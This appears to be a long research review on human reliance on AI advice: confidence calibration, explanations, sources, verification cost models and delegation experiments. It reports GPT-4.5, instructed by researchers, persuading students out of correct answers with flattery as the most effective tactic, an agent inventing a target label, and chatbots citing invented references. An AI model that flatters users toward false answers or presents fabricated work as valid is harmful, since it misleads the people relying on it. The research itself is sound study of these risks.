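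In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants had to say which of two texts a person had written. Those who got no feedback made the most errors when they were most certain, and were right less than half the time at the highest level of confidence. If they had tested an AI detector against their surest answers, an accurate detector would have seemed unreliable because it would have disagreed with most of those answers.

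### Track records, with and without feedback

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, built an experiment in which the self-test could not work. Students answered 30 hard two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. The first four discussions covered two questions that the student had confidently got right and two that the student had confidently got wrong. GPT-4.5 argued for the right answer all four times with some students and for the wrong answer all four times with others. Either way, it agreed with the student exactly twice, so students could not tell by counting agreements whether it was arguing for right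 or wrong answers. On the fifth question, it always argued against the student's answer.

| Fifth question | Students told the right answer after each discussion? | Changed their answer after four right suggestions | Changed their answer after four wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student sure and right (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
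| Student sure and right (experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

The AI's record mattered a great deal with feedback but made no detectable difference without it, since the gap between 38% and 48% is well within chance. Students in the second experiment did have some sense of how accurate the adviser had been. Asked afterwards to rate how often it had been wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the adviser that was always right a 3.0 and the one that was always wrong a 4.0. But what they did on the fifth question did not reflect this.

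GPT-4.5 was also somewhat more persuasive when it argued for the truth. On the first question, before it had a track record, it persuaded 84% of the confident students it disagreed with when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. Confident students who were right presumably held out more often because they knew something relevant. Among unsure students, GPT-4.5 was no more persuasive when it argued for the truth than when it argued for a falsehood.

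The design makes judging a chatbot harder than it is in ordinary life, where most people's confident answers are right more than half the time. But it may make judging easier in another way, because people who consult chatbots in ordinary life often have few confident answers to test them with. Jones and colleagues note that people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know. Feedback is often missing too, since the results of financial or career advice arrive late and depend on many other things, and some historical or political questions never get a settled answer.

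Trust started high in these experiments. When students got feedback, their trust rose a little for the reliable adviser and fell for the unreliable one. Adjusting trust this way gives a lot of weight to the first few outcomes, which are weak evidence. An AI that is right 80% of the time gets four in a row right 41% of the time, and one that is right 60% of the time does so 13% of the time, so a perfect start favours the better AI by only about three to one. Even a long record shows only how often the AI is right on one kind of question, not which of its suggestions are wrong.

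### What the AI's confidence is worth

An AI's confidence score can help people tell whether a particular suggestion is right, because the score changes from one suggestion to the next. The AI's metacognitive sensitivity is how well its confidence scores distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones. Researchers measure it by the area under the type 2 ROC curve, as they do for people.

In *Metacognitive sensitivity*, Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) argue that whether an AI's confidence helps the person reading it depends on how well that confidence separates the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. They start from an experiment by Bahrami and colleagues in which two people each judged which of two displays contained a higher-contrast pattern, then conferred if they disagreed. Pairs of similar ability did better together than their better member did alone, and the results fitted a model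 in which they shared how confident they were. When one partner was much better than the other, conferring made them less accurate. Lee and colleagues add that sharing confidence can help only if each partner's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They want AI systems to report how well their confidence does this, perhaps on a thermometer-like scale after a short demonstration, because most users wouldn't understand a ​technical score such as a meta-d′ of 3.2. The paper presents no new data, and nobody yet knows whether such a display would improve decisions.

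Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested the effect of the confidence scores themselves. They assigned 110 people to five AIs. In each of 100 rounds, participants watched coloured dots scroll past for three seconds and said which of four colours was the most common. They rated their confidence, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could then revise their own answer. At the end of each round they learned the right answer.

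| AI's accuracy | Area under the AI's type 2 ROC curve | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.78 |

The first four AIs were equally accurate, but people gained at least twice as much from the one with the most informative confidence as from the one whose confidence was noise. The fifth AI helped people more than the first three did, even though it was no better at the task than they were on their own.

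A less accurate AI can lead to better results if its confidence shows when it is right. The fifth AI is right in only 55 of 100 rounds, but its confidence marks those rounds almost perfectly, so a person can follow it in those and answer the other 45 herself. If she gets 57% of the 45 right, that adds about 26 correct answers, for a total of 81. The first AI is right in 66 rounds, but she cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones, so she can do little better than follow it every time and score 66. The participants' scores were close to both figures.

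By the same arithmetic, a less accurate AI is the better partner only if the person is reasonably good at the questions that are hard for the AI. If she got only 30% of the remaining 45 right, her total would fall to about 68. If she got none right, she would finish on 55 and should have chosen the more accurate AI. Li and Steyvers say the less accurate AI is not the better partner when the person performs at chance, but the accuracy they plot for this case is 1%. Someone guessing among four colours would be right 25% of the time and would do about equally well with either AI. The difference in accuracy also has to be modest, since an AI that was right 90% of the time would beat the total of 81 even if its confidence were uninformative.

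The person deciding must also know what the AI's confidence means. The mathematical model behind the experiment assumes a person who knows exactly how the AI's confidence relates to its accuracy, and the participants had 100 right answers to help them work this out. Most users get no such help. They also don't often face a clear choice between a more accurate AI and one whose confidence is more informative. When Li and Steyvers compared 102 variants of older open-weight language models on a reading test, the more accurate ones usually had more informative confidence (a correlation of 0.84).

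### How well language models' confidence tracks their accuracy

The researchers set the sensitivity of the dot-counting AIs. Chatbot users can ask for a confidence percentage, but its usefulness varies a lot between models. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and GPT-5 scored between 0.117 and 0.141, depending on how much reasoning it did. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying "50%" every time. It gave nearly all of its answers a confidence of either about 25% or more than 80%. All of these models now have successors.

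Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right. It scored 0.103, better than the 0.143 it would have scored by saying "83%" each time, so its confidence carried some information about which answers were right. Some of that improvement was probably easy to achieve, because no model could know the answers to a quarter of the questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A model can improve its score a good deal just by being less confident about those answers than about its arithmetic. Users most need a warning on hard questions, but *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found that a language model's confidence ranked its answers poorly on the hardest English questions in its test.

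The timing of a model's confidence rating also matters. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence ratings from before and after it solved mathematics problems. The earlier ratings predicted which answers would be correct no better than chance (area under the curve 0.50), while the later ones did much better (0.79). The gain was smaller for factual recall, where there is less working to look back on. A user may therefore learn much less by asking "can you do this?" beforehand than by asking "how sure are you of that?" after the model answers.

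Small models that run on a laptop or phone can be far worse. On a hard ten-option test in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), Gemma-3-4B got 16% of the questions right, and its stated confidence was off by 78 percentage points on average. The probabilities a model computes for its answers, which users normally don't see, may be a better guide to whether it is right than the confidence it states. In every model that *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested, these probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better (area under the ROC curve of 0.63 to 0.75) than stated confidence did (0.53 to 0.60).

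*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) illustrates the effect weak sensitivity can have, using a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. Reducing the errors to 5% by dropping the least confident answers would also remove more than half of the right ones.

People respond to an AI's confidence, whether or not that confidence is justified. *Three Challenges* reports that they are most likely to follow an AI when it is confident and they are not. Their confidence in their own answers also drifts towards the AI's, though in *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) feedback after each decision weakened the drift. This drift could undermine the self-test described above, because people whose confidence comes partly from the AI no longer have an independent standard for checking it.

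### Fluency, length and explanations

Most chatbot answers come without a confidence percentage, and readers judge them by the writing. When a person gives a fluent and detailed answer, it is some evidence of knowledge, because it is hard to write at length about something one doesn't understand. Language models, however, write fluently about nearly everything. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people prefer longer and more detailed explanations, and suggests that models produce them because developers train models on people's preferences. An answer's length may therefore reflect what readers like more than whether the answer is true.

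Kim and colleagues measured how explanations and sources affect people's reliance on AI answers. They gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions each, along with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, wrote Theta's responses, and the researchers arranged for half of the answers to be wrong. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither. Participants got no feedback.

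| | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreed with Theta when it was right** | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| **Agreed with Theta when it was wrong** | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |

Explanations increased people's agreement with both right and wrong answers. They also made people more confident and less curious. When Theta was right and gave no sources, 71% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question after an answer without an explanation, compared with 28% after an answer with one.

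In the first column, people agreed with bare answers more often when the answers were wrong. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so Theta's wrong answers tended to be the ones people would have guessed anyway. Answers that matched people's own view misled them even without an explanation.

An AI's arguments can persuade people to give up correct answers they were sure of. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, half of the students got only a message stating which answer was supposedly correct, with no discussion. On the last question, where the student was sure and right and the AI was wrong, the message changed 17% of answers, while a conversation with GPT-4.5 changed 42%. Across the experiments, flattering the student was the tactic most often associated with successful persuasion.

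A chatbot's explanation supports its answer but doesn't necessarily describe how the model reached it. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, many participants, especially those who knew little about language models, took such explanations as a fair account of the model's reasoning. Even an accurate account may not help. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), some participants saw the inner workings of a simple prediction model. They were better at anticipating its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

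A wrong answer's explanation is more useful when it contains an error the reader can notice. Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and none of the right ones did. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People still agreed with the self-contradicting answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. There were only three self-contradicting explanations, so something else about those questions may explain part of the gap.

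Feedback may also help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), which pools earlier experiments, concludes that explanations improve the joint results of people and AI mainly when people can learn from outcomes how reliable the AI is.

### Cited sources

In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources were the only addition that made people agree more with the AI's right answers and less with its wrong ones. The gains were small. People got 53% of the questions right with sources alone and 45% with neither sources nor explanations, while random guessing would have got 50%.

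Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how accurate the AI is. People did best with sources alone when Theta was wrong, and with sources plus an explanation when it was right. On these figures, adding the explanation gives more right answers overall if the AI is right more than about 57% of the time, assuming people would treat a better AI's answers the same way. However, people would also agree with a larger share of its wrong answers.

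A citation gives readers something to check, but the source may not exist or may not support the claim. Kim and colleagues cite studies that found both problems in chatbots and AI search engines. The sources in their experiment came from the search engine Perplexity AI and were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so the results show the effects of good sources. Some participants treated the presence of links as a sign of quality. Twenty-nine said they had rejected an answer from Theta, the AI system in the experiment, because it had no links, although Theta's answers were right equally often with and without sources.

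Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a link and 45 opened one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw the links but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Even after opening a source, they still gave Theta's wrong answer in the other 63% of cases.

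## How task skill and self-monitoring combine in the choice

A person who disagrees with an AI has some sense of how sure she is of her own answer and how reliable the AI is. To decide what to do, she has to combine these into an estimate of the chance that the AI is right this time, then weigh that against how much harm a mistake would do and how much effort a check would take. Few people do this consciously, but working through the calculation shows which abilities matter and how much.

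### The cheapest of three options

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the person and the AI have picked different ones, so exactly one of them is right. Let p be the probability that the AI is right, L the loss from a wrong final answer, c the time and effort of checking, and r the chance that a check finds the right answer.

| Choice | Expected cost | With L = 100, c = 10 and r = 0.95 |
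|---|---|---|
| Accept | (1 − p) × L | 100 × (1 − p) |
| Override | p × L | 100 × p |
| Verify | c + (1 − r) × L | 15 |

She should choose the option with the smallest expected loss. With these numbers, the expected loss from checking is always 15, with 10 from the effort and 5 from the risk that the check misleads her. So she should accept when p is above 0.85, override when p is below 0.15, and check when p is in between.

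In the formula, a failed check leads to a wrong answer. If a failed check instead turns up nothing and she falls back on the likelier answer, the expected loss from checking falls slightly, and checking is worthwhile for any p between about 0.105 and 0.895. If the stakes, L, were 10 instead of 100, checking would never be worthwhile, because the loss from the check itself would equal the loss from a wrong answer. She should then go with the likelier answer. In *PA-User* (2026), a simulation of people reading content that may be AI-generated, simulated users face a similar choice between accepting, verifying and discarding, and they accept everything when the stakes are zero.

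In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) studied a system that gets a quick, fallible score for each of a language model's answers and can also use a reliable check that takes more resources, such as a human inspection. They proved that a rule with two thresholds is optimal under fairly general conditions. If the score is calibrated, the best policy rejects answers below the lower threshold, accepts those above the higher one and uses the reliable check in between.

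The thresholds can differ because the two kinds of error can carry different penalties. When an AI flags a possible cancer, wrongly overriding it means a missed cancer, and wrongly accepting it means a needless recall. If the penalty is 100 for a missed cancer, 30 for a needless recall and still 15 for a check, a radiologist should override only when p is below 0.15, but accept whenever it is above 0.5.

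### Combining two judgements

The value of p depends on both parties. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, a person 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The AI alone will be right on 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of questions and the person alone on 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%. They therefore disagree on 44%, and in those cases

p = 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12) ≈ 0.73

The calculation is easier in odds. The AI's odds of being right are 4 to 1 and the person's are 1.5 to 1. Dividing the first by the second gives 2.67 to 1, or a probability of 0.73, as before. For a single question, she can replace these long-run averages with each one's chance of being right on that question, as long as the confidence behind those figures is calibrated.

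| Person's chance of being right | AI's chance of being right | p | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 0.73 | Verify, at 15 |
| 60% | 95% | 0.93 | Accept, at 7 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.31 | Verify, at 15 |
| 97% | 80% | 0.11 | Override, at 11 |

Suppose a wrong answer counts as a loss of 100 and checking as a loss of 15. A person working with an AI that is right 80% of the time then needs to be about 96% sure of her own answer before she overrides the AI without checking. If she is overconfident, and is right on only 80% of the questions on which she feels 97% sure, she has a 50% chance of being right when she and the AI disagree. Each unchecked override then has an expected loss of 50, compared with 15 for checking.

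If checking is impossible, the rule is simply to follow whoever is more likely to be right. Li and Steyvers derive a switch-point, the level of AI confidence at which the AI is as accurate as the person, above which the person should follow the AI. For someone who is right 55% of the time, their formula predicts final scores of 71%, 76% and 82% with the three 66%-accurate AIs whose confidence carried information. Participants in their dot-counting experiment, who got feedback after every round, scored only 2 to 4 percentage points lower, although they could have beaten these predictions by also using changes in their own confidence.

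A computer can combine the human and AI judgments instead of leaving that to the person. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) did this with logistic regression. The method gives each team member's choice a plus or minus sign, multiplies it by that member's confidence and by a weight learned from questions with known answers, and adds up the results. In the test, neuroscientists and language models had to tell a real research abstract from a version with altered results. The experts were slightly less accurate than the models, yet adding a human to any combination of the three models improved the team. When the researchers kept the choices but dropped the confidence, teams with a human no longer reliably did better. The models were versions of Llama 2, released in 2023, and the researchers chose models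 and test cases to keep the gap in accuracy small, so an expert would add less to a team with a much stronger model.

### Confidence shared between two people

The idea of weighting answers by confidence draws heavily on research on pairs of people. Lee and colleagues drew on the contrast experiments in *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010), which tested what partners need to tell each other. Pairs who could talk did better than their better member, even when nobody told them the right answers, while pairs who could exchange only their choices did no better than that member, even with feedback on every trial.

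Bahrami and colleagues' confidence-sharing model puts a ceiling on the gain. If s₁ and s₂ measure how sensitive each partner is to small differences in contrast, the pair's sensitivity is at most

s(pair) = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

Two equally good partners reach 1.41 times the sensitivity of either alone. If one is only 30% as sensitive as the other, the pair reaches 0.92 times the better partner's level, so the better partner would do better alone. Working together helps only if the weaker partner is more than about 41% as sensitive as the stronger one. Below that level, the pair loses accuracy because each person's confidence reflects their own noisy view of the evidence, and taking both at face value gives the weaker partner too much weight. A person who gives her own confidence the same weight as that of a far better AI would presumably make the same mistake.

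Partners also need a common scale for expressing confidence. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* cites an experiment in which pairs gained more when their ways of expressing confidence converged more closely. An AI that reports "80%" and a person who says "fairly sure" have no shared history of aligning what those expressions mean.

Confidence can also be misleading. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, paired people who never met and took the answer given with more confidence. On a version of Bahrami and colleagues' task, these answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair. Koriat then used line and shape comparisons, including many that most people get wrong.

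| | Better member alone | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Most people are right** | 82% | 86% | 79% |
| **Most people are wrong** | 27% | 20% | 32% |

Koriat's explanation is that people are more confident in answers that more people share, because they all draw on the same cues. Someone who wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia can feel just as certain as someone who believes that Oslo is the capital of Norway. On questions like the first, where the popular answer is wrong, high confidence should raise p, the chance that a disagreeing AI is right, but the person can't tell from how sure she feels which kind of question she is facing.

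### What telling cases apart is worth

Suppose the AI is right in 80% of disagreements. A person who cannot tell the disagreements apart should check them all, at a cost of 15 each. Another person can sort them into two groups. The AI is right 95% of the time in the first group, which contains three quarters of the disagreements, and 35% of the time in the second. She should accept the suggestions in the first group and check those in the second.

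| | Average cost | Checks per 100 | Final errors per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Checks everything | 15 | 100 | 5 |
| Sorts the cases and checks the doubtful quarter | 7.5 | 25 | 5 |
| Checks a quarter chosen at random | 18.75 | 25 | about 16 |

The sorter makes no fewer errors than the person who checks everything, but she saves 75 checks. The last row shows someone who wrongly believes she can sort cases. She checks as much as the sorter but makes over three times as many errors, and would be better off checking everything. If there were no time for checks, the sorter could accept the first group and override the second, at an average cost of 12.5. The best option for someone who cannot sort would be to accept everything, at an average cost of 20.

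For automatic scores, Kiyani and colleagues attribute the saving to sharpness, which means that scores often fall near 0 or 1. If a calibrated score stays around 0.5, the system has to run the reliable check nearly every time, unless errors do little harm.

### Three uses of task skill

Skill at the task, or first-order skill, affects the choice in three ways. First, it makes a person's own answer more accurate, which lowers p when she disagrees with the AI. Second, it makes her checks easier and more reliable. If an expert can cut c from 10 to 5 and raise r from 0.95 to 0.99, her total loss from checking is 6, and she should check whenever p is between 0.06 and 0.94. Third, it helps her notice when something is wrong with a suggestion, so she can sort good suggestions from bad ones.

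Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, separate some of these effects in a mathematical model. A worker can do a task herself or give it to an AI, inspect the result and redo the task if she finds an error. For a task that she gives to the AI,

chance of success = a + (1 − a) × d × h

Here a is the AI's accuracy, h is the worker's, and d is the chance that she detects an AI error. Her accuracy matters even when she delegates, because she has to do the task herself after finding an error. In one of their examples, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. If she catches half of the AI's errors, 78% of the delegated tasks succeed. If she catches fewer than 38%, she would be more accurate working alone. The model assumes that she never mistakes a good result for a bad one, so it somewhat overstates the benefit of checking.

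A worker cares about effort as well as accuracy. Huang and colleagues show that a worker who weighs effort against success may switch abruptly from checking everything to checking nothing. The cost model gives a simple example. Two workers face suggestions that are right 80% of the time, and checking a hundred of them takes effort equivalent to 10 errors. The first worker finds the truth in 91% of her checks and the second in 89%. Errors and effort together, checking a hundred suggestions is therefore equivalent to 19 errors for the first and 21 for the second, while accepting them all leaves either worker with 20. So the first checks every suggestion and the second accepts every one. Their totals differ by the equivalent of only one error, but the first leaves 9 actual errors per hundred and the second leaves 20. An employer who is affected by the errors but not by the effort of checking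 would see a large difference between two nearly identical workers, neither of whom is careless.

Real tasks usually require these skills together. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals spend 30 minutes on a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. They had to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company, and the instructions pointed out that the data did not record who had left. When given the whole task, the agent tended to invent a "left the company" label from some of the data and then predict that label from the same data, so the model's accuracy of around 90% or more was meaningless. Of the 15 participants who submitted a trained model, 11 had this flaw in their work.

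Experts more often broke the problem into parts and questioned the agent's assumptions, while novices more often handed over important decisions and struggled to evaluate the output. People who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid work. Participants who trusted the agent more felt more confident, but their work was no better. The study had only 20 participants, so these patterns still need testing. Still, the flaw in the finished notebook shows why noticing an error can take as much expertise as doing the job, since someone who doesn't know what to look for would see nothing wrong.

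### When errors overlap

The figure of 0.73 depends on the person and the AI making errors independently. If they are both wrong on 15 questions in a hundred instead of 8, they disagree on 30 questions instead of 44. The AI is right on 25 of those 30, so p rises to 0.83. The person has fewer chances to correct the AI because she is also wrong on more of the questions it gets wrong.

The overlap in errors also changes the choice when the person and the AI agree. With independent errors, 14% of the answers they agree on are wrong, so accepting one has an expected loss of 14, slightly less than the 15 lost by checking. With the overlap, 21% are wrong, so checking is the better choice. A person who checks only when she and the AI disagree would miss all of these errors.

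In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) built a model that combines judgements and allows for such overlap. They had 145 people and five image classifiers identify objects in pictures blurred by four levels of noise. The model assumes that each judge has a hidden score for each of 16 possible labels, and that two judges' scores may be correlated. It estimates the size of this correlation, and how reliable each judge's confidence is, from pictures with known labels. For a new picture, it calculates which label is most probable given both judgements.

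The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a machine, 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. A machine that is less accurate than a person can therefore be a better partner for her than a second person, but only if the gap in accuracy is fairly small. On the noisiest pictures, the full model got 74.8% right, compared with 73.8% without the people's confidence ratings and 70.1% without the machines' confidence scores. The machines' scores probably mattered more partly because a machine gave a probability for all 16 labels, while a person gave one label and a confidence rating of "low", "medium" or "high". The model also had known answers to learn from, which a person working through a disagreement in her head often lacks.

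### No answer of one's own, or no idea of p

Someone who has no answer of her own cannot override the AI in the sense used so far. On a two-option question, her odds are even, so p is the AI's accuracy. On an open task, such as writing a report, rejecting the AI's draft means doing the work herself. If a failure counts as a loss of 100, the work takes effort equivalent to a loss of 40, and she succeeds 75% of the time, her expected loss is 40 + 25 = 65. If the AI succeeds 65% of the time, her expected loss from accepting its draft is 35, so she may sensibly accept it even though the AI is worse at the task than she is.

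She often does not know p either. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a "blind" user who knows how reliable an AI is on average but not on the task in front of her. She adopts it if the average benefit is positive, and then relies on it even for tasks it does badly. People seem to act on their estimates of reliability. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who believed more strongly that an AI would be right were more likely to hand decisions to it. The link was strongest for grammar questions and weakest for questions about images, where most people delegated anyway. If someone believes p is 0.9 when it is 0.6, she will accept without checking, and her expected loss will be 40 instead of 15.

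For a single decision, only the average value of p matters. A person who thinks the AI is right in either 65% or 95% of disagreements, and considers both rates equally likely, should act as if p were 0.8, and check. Over many decisions, though, checking also helps her learn which rate is correct. If it is 95%, she can start accepting the AI's suggestions without checking, at an expected loss of 5 each. Accepting without checking teaches her nothing unless she finds out the outcome anyway. Kiyani and colleagues apply this idea in an algorithm that sends a few randomly chosen answers for the reliable check even when the quick score is high or low, and uses the results to adjust its thresholds.

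### Deciding what to hand over

Delegation experiments test self-monitoring more directly, because people decide whether to use the AI before they see its answer. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) asked online workers to each sort 100 images into ten categories. Some could hand any image to an AI, whose overall accuracy they knew, and they earned the same for a right answer whether they or the AI gave it. The researchers also worked out what would happen if the AI delegated instead, passing an image to a person whenever its own confidence score fell below 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone.

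| | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI that could delegate to people | 87.0% |
| Perfect division of the images | 89.9% |

People's gain from delegating was small enough to be due to chance, and they would have done better by delegating everything. In a second experiment, participants rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group could delegate freely, while researchers advised another to keep only the images they were fully certain about. The advised group delegated 34% of images, compared with 13% in the other group, but accuracy was only slightly higher, at 76.7% compared with 74.8%. Enforcing the rule raised accuracy to 77.5%, still about the same as the AI alone.

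Fügener and colleagues conclude that people delegated badly because they misjudged their own ability. People delegated the images that felt hard, so reluctance to use the AI was not the main problem. But on images that fewer than 70% of people got right, their certainty was only weakly related to how hard the image was.

That explanation is probably right but incomplete. People's certainty did track their accuracy. In the group without advice, the answers they kept were right 43%, 52%, 68% and 87% of the time as certainty rose from 1 to 4. But the rule they learned was also flawed, because it involved comparing their certainty with the AI's average accuracy of 77%. Based on the published figures, a person and the AI were both wrong on about 10% of images, whereas independent errors would have overlapped on 6.5%. The AI was therefore right on only about 64% of the images that people got wrong.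 Handing over an image with a certainty of 3, on which people were right 68% of the time, may have gained nothing. Better self-knowledge could still have helped a lot, since a person who handed over exactly the images she would have got wrong would have reached 89.9% accuracy.

The AI kept its advantage as a delegator when the images were harder. When the researchers lowered the resolution, the AI's accuracy fell to 54% and people working alone got 48%. With the best threshold, the AI could still reach about 63% by handing its doubtful cases to people.

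Feedback did not help people delegate in another experiment. One group saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the right answer after every image. They delegated 12.4% of images and got 54.4% right, compared with 12.0% and 53.4% for a group without feedback. Both groups did much worse than the earlier participants, so some may not have been paying attention. They also faced a harder problem than Li and Steyvers' participants, who did well with feedback, because they had to guess how the AI would do on an image before delegating it. Li and Steyvers' participants saw the AI's answer and confidence before making their final choice.

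## When people verify, and whether it helps

The cost calculation above assumes that every check has the same cost c and the same chance r of finding the right answer. Real checks differ in both, and in how independent they are of the AI's mistake. If an AI picked up a false claim from a popular web page, a user who searches the web to check it may find the same page and become more confident in the claim.

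### Six kinds of check

| Check | Cost | Errors it can catch | Independence from the AI's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reread the answer | Seconds | Contradictions and clashes with what the reader knows | Low, since the reader sees only what the AI wrote |
| Redo the task | As much as working without AI | Any that the person would not make herself | High, if she works without looking at the AI's answer |
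| Open the cited sources | Minutes | Invented sources and claims the source does not support | Partial, since the AI chose the sources |
| Search independently | Minutes or more | Errors that good sources contradict | Partial, since the AI may have learned from the same pages |
| Ask another AI | Seconds | Errors the two AIs do not share | Often low |
| Run a test | Varies | Whatever the test covers | High, unless the AI wrote the test |

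How well each check works depends on the task and the person, so the table is only a rough guide.

Asking a second AI is quick, but it can miss most of the first one's errors if the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two AIs answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions and each gets 20 wrong. If their errors are independent, the second AI will contradict about 16 of the first one's errors. If they have 15 errors in common, it will contradict only 5. In the image experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, machines' judgments were more closely correlated with one another than with people's, so a second AI may be a less independent check than the user's own judgment.

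Most of these checks can also fail for practical reasons. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers think aloud while using chatbots for half an hour on tasks from their own research. Some followed links to missing or wrong pages. One asked a chatbot for sources three times and got invented references in a convincing academic format, along with the same two only partly relevant links. Another searched a paper for "mind perception theory", a phrase the chatbot had used, and found the passage only after dropping the word "theory". Searching this way failed for others because the chatbot had reworded the source or they could not remember its exact phrase.

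One researcher distrusted ChatGPT's arithmetic and ran its worked example of a formula in a programming environment. That test could reveal an arithmetic error, but not whether ChatGPT had used the wrong formula.

### What triggers a check

Most people say they check AI output at least sometimes. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a written online survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of the 187 who used chatbots, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% selectively and 11% never. A quarter said that whether they checked depended on the consequences of a mistake, and some went by gut feeling. But some of those who said they always verified also admitted accepting summaries uncritically, so the survey probably overstates how much people check.

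Logs of what people do show a different pattern. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people answer six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. Each question came with an answer from a GPT-4.1 chatbot, which was right on three questions and wrong on three. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button for a Google search or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. 82 people opened at least one ordinary web page (anything other than a chatbot or an AI summary) on all six questions, 63 never opened one, and only 54 did so on some questions but not others.

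Afterwards, 115 of the 199 people wrote that they had checked only under certain conditions, so many of them probably behaved more uniformly than they realised. They had little reason to vary, though, since all six questions were factual and had the same low stakes. The correctness of the chatbot's answer had no detectable effect on whether people opened a web page. People opened pages more often if they trusted chatbots less and, to a smaller extent, if they thought a question was hard for the chatbot.

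If people cannot tell which answers need checking, a display of the AI's uncertainty might show them. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with a response that GPT-4o mini had written in advance. Half of the responses were wrong. Participants could click links in the response or search Google in a panel beside it. The researchers divided them into four groups:

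- One group saw no sign of uncertainty.
- One saw a single uncertainty score for the whole response.
- One saw a diagram that split the response into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score.
- One saw shading on individual words, darker where the model had been less sure of the word.

According to the logs, people who saw the diagram searched on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right. People who saw a single score reported searching on 53% of the questions it got wrong and 38% of those it got right. In the other two groups, search rates did not differ significantly between wrong and right answers.

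There is no sign that the diagram or the single score made people check more of the AI's errors, though both may have saved people some needless checks. People with no display reported searching on 57% of wrong answers and 48% of right ones. People with a single score searched no more often on wrong answers and less often on right ones. The diagram group searched on wrong answers about as often as the group with no display searched overall. The gap between wrong and right answers was 15 points with a single score and 9 points with no display, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

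The diagram reduced checking overall. People who saw it clicked links on about a third of questions, compared with more than half in the group with no display, and searched on 25% instead of 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a kind of internal check in place of outside ones. If so, that check was not very independent, because the model that wrote the answers also produced the scores.

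### Errors that look normal

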